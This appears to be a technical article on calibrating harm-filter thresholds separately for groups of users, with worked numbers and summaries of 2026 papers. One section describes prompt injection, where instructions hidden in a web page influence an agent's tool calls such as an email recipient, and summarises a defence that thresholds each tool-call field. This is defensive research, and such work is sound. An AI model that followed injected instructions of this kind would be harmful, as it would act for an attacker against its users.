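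Each condition on these results leaves a way around the barrier, but each way has a drawback. The results cover only deterministic rules, so an operator could use a random one. With nine harmful texts, it could toss a coin, use the lowest score as the threshold on heads and block everything on tails. A new harmful text has a 1 in 10 chance of scoring below the other nine, so the overall chance of a miss is half of 10%, or 5%. The guarantee holds, but the group still has no service when the coin lands tails.

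The results also concern the worst case, so a looser threshold would break the guarantee for some population, but not necessarily for the operator's own. An operator who knew the shape of the score distribution could set a useful threshold from 18 texts, though the guarantee would then depend on that knowledge being accurate. Finally, the results assume that the rule uses only the group's own examples, so methods that also use data from other groups can avoid this limit if the operator accepts their assumptions.

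Two shortcuts are riskier. The first is to relax a group's target after seeing how few examples it has. The barrier results assume a target fixed in advance, and Aldirawi and Guo say that choosing it afterwards needs a separate proof. The second, for losses weighted by severity, is to set B to the largest loss in the sample. A smaller B would lower the minimum number of examples, but B has to be the largest loss that any text in the group could cause, and the sample may not include the most harmful texts.

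Aldirawi and Guo set a threshold for each group using 2,428 photographs of eyes, graded from 0 to 4 for damage caused by diabetes. The model gives a set of possible grades for each photograph, and the loss is the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the set. This loss can reach 4, so a target of 0.1 requires at least 39 examples per group. Grade 3 had too few, with 23.5 examples on average, so its threshold fell back to the most cautious setting in all 100 random splits.

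Merging grades 3 and 4 into one severe group gave about 112 examples, enough for an informative threshold. With a single threshold for all patients, this group's loss was 0.208, twice the target. Separate thresholds reduced it to 0.036. The loss fell far below the target because grades included under another group's threshold can also bring the prediction set closer to the true grade. A filter can't benefit in this way, since it either blocks a text or doesn't. The data are also in question because Aldirawi and Guo could not confirm that the classifier had never trained on these photographs.

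Some groups can have too few examples even when the average per group is sufficient. In another of their simulations, 100 examples fell into eight cells, an average of 12.5 per cell, and a 10% target needed only nine per cell. But the cells were unequal in size, so 47.8% of them fell back to the most cautious setting.

### The rounding loss

For groups just above the barrier, as for a single population, rounding can make the filter stricter than the target requires. Two languages with the same target and almost the same amount of data can therefore have noticeably different filters. With a 5% target, the expected miss rate is 2.6% for a language with 38 harmful examples and 5% for one with 39, so the filter blocks more harmless text in the first language.

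Aldirawi and Guo show that no deterministic rule that ignores the order of the examples can do better on untied scores. The loss is always smaller than 1/(n_g + 1), so it hardly matters for a group with 1,000 examples. Choosing the threshold at random can remove the loss here too. With 38 examples, the operator can use the second-lowest score with 95% probability and the lowest otherwise, which makes the expected miss rate exactly 5%.

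### Twenty groups at once

Suppose an operator has 20 groups of equal size, each with 19 harmful examples, and a target miss rate of 5%. Each group has just the minimum number of examples needed for that target, and all 20 guarantees on the expected miss rate hold.

The true miss rates can still be poor. With 19 examples, a group's miss rate has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 10%, as in a single population, so on average 2.7 of the 20 groups will exceed it. If the groups' calibration samples are independent, the chance that at least one group does is

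1 − (1 − 0.135)²⁰,

or about 94%. In half of all calibrations, the worst-served group will have a miss rate above 16%.

A claim about all groups together needs more than 95% confidence in each one. If 20 independent groups each have up to a 5% chance of exceeding their limit, the chance that at least one does can reach 64%. To be 95% confident that all 20 miss rates are within the target, the operator can use Bonferroni's correction, which allows each group a failure probability of 0.05/20, or 0.25%. This works even if the groups' errors are related. The formula for the smallest sample, log δ ÷ log(1 − α), then gives 117 examples per group for a 5% target and 597 for a 1% target.

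The table gives the minimum number of harmful examples per group and the average number of random texts that annotators would have to label for all 20 groups, if 0.5% of texts are harmful.

| Guarantee | Per group, 5% target | Total labels | Per group, 1% target | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In expectation | 19 | 76,000 | 99 | 396,000 |
| 95% confidence in each group | 59 | 236,000 | 299 | 1,196,000 |
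| 95% confidence in all 20 together | 117 | 468,000 | 597 | 2,388,000 |

At 30 seconds per text, the last figure comes to about 19,900 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one annotator. Even for the joint guarantee at 5%, using the minimum of 117 examples makes the filter block much more harmless text than a 5% miss rate would require, because the threshold is the lowest score in each group and the expected miss rate is only 0.8%.

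Correcting for more groups adds few examples per group, but each new group needs its own full set. Going from 20 groups to 40 raises the minimum for a 5% target only from 117 to 131 harmful examples per group, while the total rises from 2,340 to 5,240.

### When a shared threshold does better

An operator that cares more about actual miss rates than about a formal guarantee may do better with one threshold for several groups. A shared threshold gives each group a fixed error, Δ, the difference between its miss rate and the target. More data from other groups will not remove this error. A separate threshold has an expected miss rate close to the target, but the true rate varies from one calibration to the next with a standard deviation of about

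√(α(1 − α)/n_g).

The typical error of a separate threshold equals the fixed error of the shared one, Δ, when n_g equals α(1 − α)/Δ². For a 5% target and a fixed error of 2 percentage points, that is about 119 harmful examples. With fewer, the separate threshold is typically further from the target than the shared one. The break-even number is 475 for a fixed error of 1 point and 19 for 5 points, and 19 is also the minimum needed to set a separate threshold at all. In the invented service, the shared threshold is 38 points off for Swahili, so a separate one is better as soon as the group has enough harmful examples to set it.

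*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the thresholds themselves. It gives the squared error of a separate threshold as σ²/n_g, where σ² measures how much the estimate varies and n_g is the number of examples in the group. The squared error of a shared threshold is σ²/n + b², where n is the number of examples in all groups together and b is the distance between the group's ideal threshold and the shared one.

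These break-even numbers are only a rule of thumb. The formula leaves out the sampling error of the shared threshold and is rough for small groups. It also gives the two errors equal weight, although the fixed error affects the same people in the same way after every calibration, while the sampling error changes direction. The operator also does not know Δ. With 119 harmful examples, the standard error of a measured 5% miss rate is 2 points, as large as the difference being measured. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 475 examples, and an operator with that many usually has enough data for a separate threshold.

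### Separate thresholds for the parts of a tool call

The same method can protect parts of an action instead of groups of people. AI agents act through tool calls, such as a command to send an email with a recipient, a subject and a body. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The page may harmlessly influence the body of the email, but not its recipient.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives each role in a tool call its own threshold and risk limit. The roles include targets (such as recipients and payment accounts), credentials, commands and ordinary content. A detector scores how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced each field, and the system blocks fields that score above the threshold for their role. The researchers tested this on recorded runs of six older language models in AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks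 of attacks on agents.

The overall average hid failures in the dangerous fields. On InjecAgent, a system with a single 10% limit for all fields let through only 2.9% overall, but this included every attacked target field. Under a 1% limit for target fields, systems that kept one threshold but reweighted the loss to emphasise risky fields either exceeded the limit, reaching 21.2% in one case, or left one model able to complete only 0.4% of its tasks. Systems with separate thresholds let through 0.0–0.3% of target fields with an attacker's value, and the agents completed 9.4–14.9% of their tasks.

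Those rates are lower than the method should give. Calibration used 145 to 531 target fields, depending on the model, and with untied scores the expected rate would be at least 0.5% for any sample of that size. The most likely explanation is that many fields shared a score, which made the thresholds stricter than necessary. The detector in this comparison also had access to the attacker's text. With a detector that a real service could use, the agents completed 9.9% of tasks when the system rejected suspicious calls, compared with 35.1% without a defence. Restoring suspicious fields to a trusted value raised the completion rate to 25.2%. The system interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields.

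Credentials had too few calibration fields to support a separate 1% limit. Each split contained between 0 and 22 of them, so the lowest limit the data could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrated credentials together with targets and commands. The combined group met its 1% limit, but that does not guarantee 1% for credentials, which make up only a small part of it. A 1% limit with 95% confidence needs about 300 credential fields, and all six models together supplied about 91.

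The limit in this work is also easier to meet than a limit on the miss rate, because it bounds the share of all target fields, attacked or not, that get through with an attacker's value. Attackers had targeted 85–94% of these fields in the benchmarks, so the two measures differed little there. In ordinary use, if attacks reached only 1% of target fields, a system that stopped none of them would still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues describe a version that avoids this problem by calibrating only on attacked fields, which correspond to the "harmful and in group g" cells of a filter.

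Setting a separate threshold for each role mattered more than the conformal correction. The researchers kept the thresholds fixed and changed the model or the type of attack in eight ways. Separate thresholds met a 2% limit in every case, with or without the correction, while a single conformal threshold met it in 57.5% of cases on average. After recalibration on the new data, however, the correction raised the share of cases within the limit from 89.4% to 97.5%.

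### Two tests with small groups

In *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026) used images to measure the drawbacks of separate thresholds. Their models mark the pixels that belong to an object, and the target was to miss at most 10% of those pixels on average. Each of the two tests used 400 calibration images.

| | Worst group's miss rate, shared threshold | Worst group's miss rate, separate thresholds | Size of marked area relative to the true one, shared | Relative size, separate |
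|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps, grouped by size | 24.9% | 9.8% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Street scenes, grouped by amount of road | 18.7% | 10.2% | 2.9 | 50.8 |

On the polyp images, separate thresholds fixed the worst group's miss rate with almost no drawback. On the street scenes, they also brought the worst group close to the target, but the model marked areas about 50 times too large, which Combes and colleagues attribute to groups with too few calibration images. For a filter, the equivalent would be a threshold so low that it blocks most of what a group writes. A real system could not use these thresholds as they stand, because assigning an image to a group requires knowing the correct answer, such as the true size of the polyp.

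Rafe and Das reached a more negative conclusion from survey data. They predicted how 4,591 American adults answered a five-point question about how they expected AI to affect the country. For each person, they produced a set of possible answers that should include the person's actual answer 90% of the time. They divided the respondents into 12 groups by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration examples each, and repeated the test on 100 random splits.

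For the most accurate of the four models, a shared threshold left an average gap of 13.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-covered groups. Separate thresholds widened the gap to 14.7 points and slightly increased the average set size, from 3.240 answers to 3.275. The increase was concentrated in small groups. Black college graduates, with 45 calibration examples, had 0.442 more answers per set, while the largest group had 0.033 fewer. Moving each group's threshold part of the way back toward the shared one narrowed the gap to 13.3 points, but this method doesn't guarantee coverage for each group.

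Rafe and Das conclude that separate thresholds do not reliably fix unfairness when groups are small, but their averages for each group are more favourable to separate thresholds. Over the 100 splits, average coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% across groups with the shared threshold and from 89.7% to 93.5% with separate ones. Average coverage for Black college graduates, the worst-covered group under the shared threshold, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%.

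The two results are compatible because the theorem bounds each group's average coverage over many calibrations, and those averages came close to the target or exceeded it. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group coverage within each split, so it grows when thresholds become noisier. The researchers also weighted respondents to represent the US population, which the theorem does not cover. Some of the gap is noise in the test, since coverage measured on 32 people has a standard error of about 5 points.

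## Handling small and overlapping groups

Using a separate threshold for each group requires every user to belong to exactly one group and every group to have enough harmful examples. But a Swahili-speaking teenager belongs to at least two groups, and some languages will never have even 19 harmful texts. Operators can't avoid groups by guaranteeing a bound for each individual text, because no useful guarantee of that kind exists.

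### Why no rule can protect every text

Suppose an operator guarantees that each individual harmful text has at most a 5% chance of getting through a filter. Take any text, such as a birthday greeting, that the filter lets through in more than 5% of calibrations. Now imagine a population where this text is harmful but appears only once in a billion texts. A calibration set of a few thousand texts will almost never include it, so the operator will choose the same thresholds as before. The filter will still let the text through more than 5% of the time, so the guarantee fails for this population.

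Since the operator has assumed nothing about the population, the guarantee must hold there too. The filter must therefore block the greeting, and every other text, in at least 95% of calibrations. Vovk's proof that individual guarantees are useless without further assumptions uses the same idea.

An operator can guarantee miss rates for groups that are common enough to appear in the calibration set. For rarer groups, the operator has to assume that similar texts have similar scores, and the guarantee fails if they don't.

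### Overlapping groups and the stricter threshold

The simplest way to handle overlap is to treat every combination of groups as its own group. With m overlapping groups, this can create 2^m cells. Ten groups give up to 1,024 cells, which need at least 19,456 harmful texts for a 5% target, even if the texts are spread evenly. If 2% of texts are harmful, annotators would have to read about 973,000 texts to find that many.

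Aldirawi and Guo prove that an operator can instead calibrate each original group separately and combine the results. Their models output sets of possible answers, and an input in several groups gets every answer that any of those groups would include. A filter would therefore apply the lower of the two groups' thresholds to a text from a user in both. Bairaktari and colleagues trace the idea of using the most cautious setting to 2021 work by Rina Foygel Barber and others.

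The teenagers' threshold is calibrated on all harmful texts from teenagers, so its expected miss rate among them is at most 5%. Some teenagers get a lower threshold because they also speak Swahili, but lowering a threshold can't add misses. The same argument works for Swahili speakers, so both bounds hold for samples of any size. Each group needs only 19 harmful texts of its own.

The operator loses precision. Suppose 10% of teenagers' harmful texts are in Swahili and the rest are in English, and the teenagers' own threshold misses 23% of the Swahili texts and 3% of the English ones, or 5% overall. If the stricter Swahili threshold reduces the Swahili miss rate to 5%, the teenagers' overall miss rate falls to 3.2%. The filter is then stricter with teenagers than their target requires, and it blocks more of their harmless text.

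The method also doesn't bound the miss rate for Swahili-speaking teenagers as a group. If they write 20% of the harmful Swahili texts, the filter could miss 25% of theirs and still meet the 5% target for Swahili. The group bounds don't guarantee a 5% miss rate overall, either. If two groups each account for 60% of harmful texts and overlap in 20%, a 5% miss rate in each can produce a 6% miss rate overall, provided all the misses fall outside the overlap. To bound the overall rate, Aldirawi and Guo include everyone as an additional group.

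In a simulation with three overlapping groups, 100 calibration examples and a target error rate of 10%, using one threshold for everybody produced prediction sets that left out the right answer 12.1% of the time in a rare group. Splitting the data into eight cells reduced this to 0.5%, but only because many cells defaulted to the most cautious setting, so the sets contained an average of 6.3 of the eight possible answers. Combining separately calibrated groups gave an error rate of 6.2% with an average of 4.6 answers per set.

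### Calibrating the whole rule at once

Aldirawi and Guo's second method calibrates the rule that the service will use. The operator first uses separate data to choose an offset for each group, such as adding 0.2 to the harm score of every Swahili text. On fresh calibration data, the operator then finds the threshold each group needs on the adjusted scores and applies the lowest one to everybody. The bound holds in every group even if the offsets are poor, because nobody gets a higher threshold than their group needs.

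Without offsets, this method can't do better than the first for a filter that only blocks or passes texts. Both start from the same group thresholds, but the first gives each user the lowest threshold among that user's groups, while this one gives every user the lowest threshold across all groups. Good offsets could make this method better than the first.

The second method does better when losses are graded. If a model predicts disease severity from 0 to 4, a set that includes grade 3 is only one step away from a true grade of 4. An answer included because of one group's calibration can therefore reduce another group's loss. The first method doesn't account for this when setting each group's threshold, so it is stricter than necessary. In a simulation with three ordered answers, a target loss of 0.1 and 6,400 examples, the worst group's loss was 0.055 with the first method and 0.088 with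 the second method using learned offsets. The second method's sets were smaller, at 2.74 answers instead of 2.87. With only 100 examples, learning the offsets used so much of the data that the second method returned every answer.

The result was reversed on the eye photographs that Aldirawi and Guo had used to test separate thresholds, where the first method produced smaller sets than the second. The comparison used four overlapping groups of grades and a target loss of 0.1. The first method kept the four losses between 0.036 and 0.058, and its sets contained 2.32 grades on average. The second method, without offsets, averaged 2.52 grades because the group with severe disease needed a cautious threshold, which then applied to everyone. This lowered the loss for healthy eyes to 0.002, far below the target.

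When the researchers used three quarters of the data to learn offsets, the severe group had too few examples left in 98% of the random splits. The second method then returned nearly all five grades for every patient, compared with an average of 3.77 for the first method. If one group were too small, a filter calibrated with the second method would block everyone's texts, while one calibrated with the first would block only texts from that group's members, including those who also belong to a larger group.

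### Fitting thresholds by regression

Regression methods give each group an adjustment and add the adjustments for all of a user's groups to a base threshold. For example, if the base threshold is 0.60, Swahili lowers it by 0.25, and being a teenager lowers it by 0.10, then a Swahili-speaking teenager gets a threshold of 0.25. These methods need one adjustment for each group rather than one for each combination of groups.

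To find the numbers for a 5% target, the operator minimises the total penalty over the harmful calibration texts. A text with score s and threshold t has a penalty of

0.05 × (s − t) if the filter blocks it, and 0.95 × (t − s) if the filter misses it.

Raising Swahili's number slightly reduces the loss by 0.05 per unit for each harmful Swahili text the filter blocks and increases it by 0.95 per unit for each one it misses. At the best fit, these changes balance, so the filter misses 5% of the harmful Swahili texts. The same holds for teenagers and every other named group at once, apart from a few texts that score exactly at their threshold. On new texts, the miss rates will only be close to 5%, and the regression methods differ in how close they guarantee the rates will be.

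Jung and colleagues published a version in 2023 that fits the regression once. According to Bairaktari and colleagues, its proven error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the average number of examples per group, so reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. Their Kandinsky method improves this to the square root, so the same reduction takes 100 times as much. Areces and colleagues had already proved that no method can improve on the square root.

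The Kandinsky bound divides the error by the group's share of the data, as does a bound that John Duchi published in 2025, so smaller groups need more data. Getting the error below 5 points for a group with a 5% share takes 1.3 million harmful texts, including about 63,000 from the group itself. If the share is 2.5%, the total rises to about 5.1 million, including 127,000 from the group. With a separate threshold for the group, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on its share.

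In *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès refit the regression for every new input. For a filter, the operator would add the new text to the harmful calibration texts, refit, and block the text if it scores at or above its fitted threshold. A service that screens 100,000 texts a month would have to run 100,000 regressions a month. Bairaktari and colleagues extend this approach and prove that a group's expected error rate differs from the target by at most about the number of groups divided by the number of examples in that group. With ten groups, a group with 1,000 harmful texts would have an expected miss rate within about 1 percentage point of the target.

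| Method | Guarantee for each named group | Sample cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each combination | Expected miss rate at most 5%, also in each combination | 19 harmful texts in each of up to 2^m cells |
| Stricter of the overlapping thresholds | Expected miss rate at most 5% | 19 harmful texts per group |
| Jung and colleagues | Close to 5%, with high probability | Error shrinks with the fourth root of group size |
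| Kandinsky | Close to 5%, with high probability | Error shrinks with the square root, but grows as the group's share falls |
| Refitting for each text | Close to 5% in expectation | Error of about m divided by group size, and one regression per text |

In Aldirawi and Guo's simulation with overlapping groups, the Kandinsky fit exceeded its 10% target, leaving out the right answer 13.3% to 14.0% of the time overall, even with 6,400 examples. Correcting the fitted thresholds on fresh data restored the bound in each group, but with 100 examples the sets grew to include about six of the eight answers.

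Bairaktari and colleagues tested Kandinsky conformal prediction on income data from up to 31 US states, without giving the model each person's state. With 4,000 calibration examples per state, Kandinsky's error rates were closer to the target than those of the other methods, and they stayed about as close as the number of states grew.

### Falling back on a parent group

All these methods still need a reasonable number of examples from each group. A group with too few can borrow a threshold from a larger group that contains it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges groups in a tree for this purpose. The paper studies models that either answer a multiple-choice question or abstain, rather than harm filters, and it limits the share of answered questions that are wrong. The equivalent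 for a filter is the share of harmful texts among those that get through, not the miss rate.

HG-CRC groups questions in a tree. The root contains all questions, and the tree branches into subjects and then into levels of difficulty. At each node, HG-CRC tries 100 thresholds on the model's uncertainty. For each threshold, it computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate among the questions the model would answer, and it keeps the loosest threshold whose bound is at most 10%. It applies a Bonferroni correction so that the 95% confidence level covers all nodes together.

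The method calibrates the smallest groups first, then calibrates each parent group only on questions left unanswered under its subgroups' thresholds. For a new question, it first tries the threshold of the smallest group the question belongs to. If that group has no valid threshold, or the model is too uncertain to answer under that threshold, the method uses the parent group's threshold.

Salem and colleagues tested three small open models on 1,172 school science questions, using half for calibration in each of 500 random splits. The questions had no subject labels, so the tree had five nodes. Three were difficulty levels, and the other two were identical, each containing every question.

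| | Answered, one threshold | Answered, HG-CRC | Error rate, one threshold | Error rate, HG-CRC | Splits above 10%, one threshold | Splits above 10%, HG-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

HG-CRC kept the error rate within the limit, but the share of questions answered fell by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. For Qwen, the Bonferroni correction accounts for about 11 of the 37 points. Most of the rest comes from calibrating parent groups on the harder questions left over from their subgroups.

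The error rates were lower mostly because the models answered so few questions. Salem and colleagues checked this by setting a single threshold so that each model answered as many questions as it did with HG-CRC. The error rate in the worst difficulty group then exceeded 10% in 1.0% of splits for Qwen with either method, and in 2.0% and 2.2% for Llama. HG-CRC finds such a cautious setting automatically, whereas Salem and colleagues had to work out the matching threshold from the test questions' scores.

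Separate thresholds helped more when the mix of questions changed. The researchers calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and then made half of the test questions hard. With one threshold, Qwen's error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of splits and Llama's in 32%. With a separate threshold for each difficulty, neither exceeded it in any split. The model's own uncertainty defined the difficulty levels, which could have exaggerated the effect. When another model's uncertainty defined them, a single threshold still failed in 31–39% of splits across the three models, compared with 2–7% for separate thresholds. None of these separate thresholds used the tree or Bonferroni's correction.

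On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, Qwen and Gemma answered almost no questions with any method, because they got more than half of the questions wrong. Llama answered 2.7% of questions with HG-CRC and 9.1% with one threshold, and its worst group exceeded the limit by 1.4 points on average.

### Whether HG-CRC's guarantee holds

The original conformal risk control method bounds the expected loss, although Salem and colleagues describe it as a Clopper–Pearson method with a high-probability bound. It requires a loss that never rises as the rule gets stricter. The error rate among answered questions doesn't meet this condition, since stricter thresholds can remove more right answers than wrong ones.

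HG-CRC's search over 100 thresholds is also not fully justified, because it picks the loosest threshold that passes and corrects only for the number of nodes. This would be harmless for miss rates, which can only rise with the threshold. But in HG-CRC the number of answered questions also changes with the threshold, so the Clopper–Pearson bound can fail at one threshold and pass at a looser one by luck. Fixed-sequence testing would fix this.

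The test results are consistent with a problem. The single threshold, chosen by the same kind of search, exceeded 10% in 9–11% of splits, when it should have done so in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but Clopper–Pearson bounds hold for samples of any size. Some of the excess is probably noise, because the test sets had only about 586 questions, so the results don't show how much the search contributes.

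HG-CRC drops groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions, but 30 is too few to certify anything in its five-node tree. Each node has a failure probability of 1%, so even if the model answers all 30 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is

1 − 0.01^(1/30) = 14.2%,

well above the 10% limit. At least 44 questions without an error are necessary. Thirty is enough only for a tree with a single node, where the bound is 9.5%. Correcting for the 100 thresholds as well would raise the minimum from 44 to 88. The experiments don't reveal the problem because each difficulty level had far more questions than this. For a filter with a 5% limit on the miss rate, a five-node tree would need at least 90 harmful texts per node.

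Falling back to a parent's threshold can also break the guarantee for a group, because HG-CRC bounds the error rate among the questions answered at each node, not among all the questions answered in a group. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions using the threshold for hard questions and gets 10 wrong, and answers 200 leftover questions using the parent's threshold and gets 20 wrong. The error rate is 10% at both nodes. But if 50 of the leftover questions are hard and include all 20 errors, the model has got 30 of 150 hard questions wrong, or 20%.

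A filter that copied this rule could block a text under the Swahili threshold and then release it under the looser threshold for all languages. An operator should use the parent group's threshold only for groups that have none of their own.

Pooling a small group with larger, related groups guarantees only their average miss rate. For example, an operator might pool 12 harmful examples in Comorian with 100 in Swahili, a closely related language. The pooled threshold has an expected miss rate of at most 5% across the two languages. But Comorian supplies only 11% of the examples, so its own miss rate could reach 47%.

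One version of HG-CRC calibrates each level of the tree on separate data, which makes its proof cleaner. The share of science benchmark questions it answered was 0.6 to 5.5 points lower, depending on the model. The version in the main experiments reuses the same data, so its proof needs an extra allowance for error. Salem and colleagues estimate this allowance at under 1% on average but as high as 34% in the worst case. Neither version's proof accounts for the threshold search.

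### When pooling helps

Salem and colleagues also tested how far examples from elsewhere can replace a group's own. They calibrated Llama for the science questions using MMLU-Pro questions, science questions or both. With 25 science questions alone, no threshold passed and the model answered nothing, but adding the MMLU-Pro questions let it answer 32.7%. With 100 science questions, adding the MMLU-Pro questions reduced the share answered from 55.9% to 35.8%, and with 500 it reduced the share from 70.4% to 41.7%. The MMLU-Pro questions were harder, so they kept the pooled threshold too cautious.

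Borrowing from an easier group is more dangerous. Qwen's error rate was 23.3%, against the 10% limit, when the researchers calibrated it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, with another model defining difficulty. The equivalent for a filter is applying an English threshold to a language whose harmful texts score lower than English ones. Pooling is therefore safest with groups whose harmful texts score about the same as the target group's, or lower.

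The study presents two further tests as tests of HG-CRC, but their starting figures match those of the single threshold, so they provide little evidence about the tree. Flipping 5% of the calibration labels at random reduced the share of questions Qwen answered from 84.9% to 56.6%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 8.5%, without raising the error rate. Compressing the models to lower numerical precision left average error rates below 10% as long as the operator recalibrated them afterward.

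### Putting texts on a common scale

A threshold can also vary from text to text without fixed groups. In *ReCIRC*, Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate how the expected loss for each input depends on the threshold. They then use ordinary conformal risk control, with separate calibration data, to set a common level of estimated risk for all inputs. Each input gets the threshold that its own estimate requires for that level.

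For yes-or-no misses, this amounts to converting harm scores into percentiles. A score of 0.4 might be at the 20th percentile among harmful Swahili texts and the 2nd among harmful English ones. If the common level is 5%, the filter blocks a Swahili text with that score but lets an English one through.

If the estimates are wrong, the guarantee still holds on average across all users, but not for particular groups. The expected loss for any input can exceed the common level by as much as the model underestimates that input's risk. The common level may also differ from the operator's target.

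Marcondes e Resende and colleagues compared ReCIRC with a single threshold and with adaptive conformal risk control, a 2025 method that learns the threshold as a function of the input's features. The target risk was 10%. The table shows the average risk in the worst group over 20 repetitions on real data.

| | One threshold | Adaptive | ReCIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pixels in polyp images | 39.4% | 11.5% | 10.9% |
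| Missed topics in news articles | 17.2% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Letter recognition | 28.6% | 19.4% | 18.5% |
| Medical insurance costs | 20.2% | 20.6% | 12.8% |
| Superconductor temperatures | 14.6% | 13.7% | 13.3% |

ReCIRC also had the lowest worst-group risk in three simulations, at 11.3–11.8%, compared with 13.4–23.4% for a single threshold. Its average risk over all inputs stayed between 9.1% and 9.9%, so it didn't achieve this by being stricter overall. Its advantage over the adaptive method is clear for news articles and insurance costs but could be due to chance for polyps and superconductors. The superconductor result is also weak evidence because the researchers used the outcomes to define the groups.

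In the news-article test, the closest of these to text filtering, the improvement came with an increase in the average number of topics predicted per article, from 5.0 with a single threshold to 15.4 with ReCIRC. A filter could likewise block much more harmless text to protect groups whose text it classifies poorly. In letter recognition and both regression tasks, however, ReCIRC's predictions were smaller than those of a single threshold.

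Fair Risk Control, a 2024 framework, allows groups to overlap. It uses multicalibration, which repeatedly finds a group where the model's errors are too far from the target and corrects them. Multicalibration methods satisfy their constraints only up to a tolerance, and they usually allow larger errors in smaller groups.

### How wide a neighbourhood to use

Localised methods calibrate each input on examples that resemble it. For a filter, the neighbourhood of a Swahili text might range from texts in the same dialect on the same topic to all texts in related languages. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (Conrad, Isaev and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the width of the neighbourhood affects the error. The result concerns prediction sets that should contain the right answer, but the same tradeoff applies to a filter's threshold.

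The method picks a random point near the new input and weights calibration examples by their closeness to that point. The average guarantee holds however wide the neighbourhood is. If the calibration examples have too little total weight, the method uses the most cautious setting. To avoid this with a 5% target, their total weight must be at least 19 times the new input's own weight, which is the usual minimum of 19 examples when all weights are equal.

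Leaving out constants and logarithms, Conrad and colleagues prove that the error for inputs in the neighbourhood is at most about

h^β + 1/√(n × h^d).

Here h is the width of the neighbourhood, n is the number of calibration examples and d is the number of features that define similarity. The exponent β, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the scores change from one input to its neighbours. The first term is the bias from including examples that differ from the new input. The second is the sampling error, which depends on the number of examples in the neighbourhood, roughly n × h^d. With two features and β = 1, doubling the width doubles the bias but brings in four times as many examples, which halves the sampling error.

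At the best width, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β + d)). For β = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one feature and 4,096 times as much with ten, because few examples are close to a given text in all ten features. In simulations with one feature, the errors shrank at nearly the predicted rates. For β = 1, the measured exponent was −0.325, compared with a predicted −0.333.

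The bias disappears if a learned score has the same ideal threshold everywhere, which accurately converting a filter's scores to percentiles would achieve. The best neighbourhood is then as wide as possible, and localised calibration approaches a single threshold for everyone. Any error in the learned score adds directly to the error in the guarantee, so the operator still needs enough harmful texts from each group to learn the conversion.

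## Checking how much harmless text each group loses

A filter that blocks everything meets any miss target, so limiting misses does not limit over-blocking. An operator who sets a threshold for each group therefore still has to measure how much harmless text each threshold blocks.

The operator can estimate over-blocking from texts that annotators have already labelled, because the random sample they searched for harmful texts also contains many harmless ones. The operator didn't use these harmless texts to set the threshold, so the share that the filter blocks is a fair estimate of the over-blocking rate. With 400 harmless texts and a rate near 9%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Confirming small gaps between groups takes more texts. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, found over-blocking rates of 4.3% in Ukrainian and 1.3% in English, but the intervals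 overlapped.

### Three groups with the same miss target

Suppose that within each group, a filter's scores for harmless and harmful texts are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, harmless texts average 0 and harmful texts average 3. In group B, the averages are 0 and 1.5, so the filter separates harmful from harmless texts less well. In group C, the averages are 1 and 4, so the filter separates the texts as well as in group A but scores all of them one point higher.

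In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. Group A's threshold for a 5% miss rate is therefore 3 − 1.645, or about 1.36. The table shows the results of using this threshold for everyone and of giving each group its own threshold for a 5% miss rate.

| Group | Misses, A's threshold | Over-blocking, A's threshold | Own threshold | Over-blocking, own threshold |
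|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 8.8% | 1.36 | 8.8% |
| B | 44% | 8.8% | −0.14 | 56% |
| C | 0.4% | 36% | 2.36 | 8.8% |

A separate threshold lowers group C's over-blocking rate from 36% to 8.8% and raises its miss rate only to the target. If group B writes 10,000 texts and 200 are harmful, a separate threshold makes the filter catch about 78 more harmful texts but also block about 4,600 more harmless ones, or about 59 for each extra harmful text caught.

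The over-blocking rate at a 5% miss target is

Φ(1.645 − d),

where d is the distance between the group's two averages and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Moving both averages up or down leaves d unchanged, so a shift in scores does no damage once the group has its own threshold. Collecting more calibration data doesn't change d either. Only a filter that separates the group's texts better can do that. Raising d from 1.5 to 2.5 in group B would cut over-blocking from 56% to 20%.

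Real filters show both problems. Some separate a group's harmful texts from its harmless ones even less well than in group B, as Qwen3Guard did with Hindi written in Latin letters.

### Finding out which problem a group has

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures that distinguish a shift in a group's scores from poor separation between its harmful and harmless texts. Each measure is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where the two texts may come from different groups. The three-group model gives these values with group A as the comparison.

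| Harmful text from | Harmless text from | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group itself | The group itself | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Group A | The group itself | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| The group itself | Group A | 0.86 | 0.998 |

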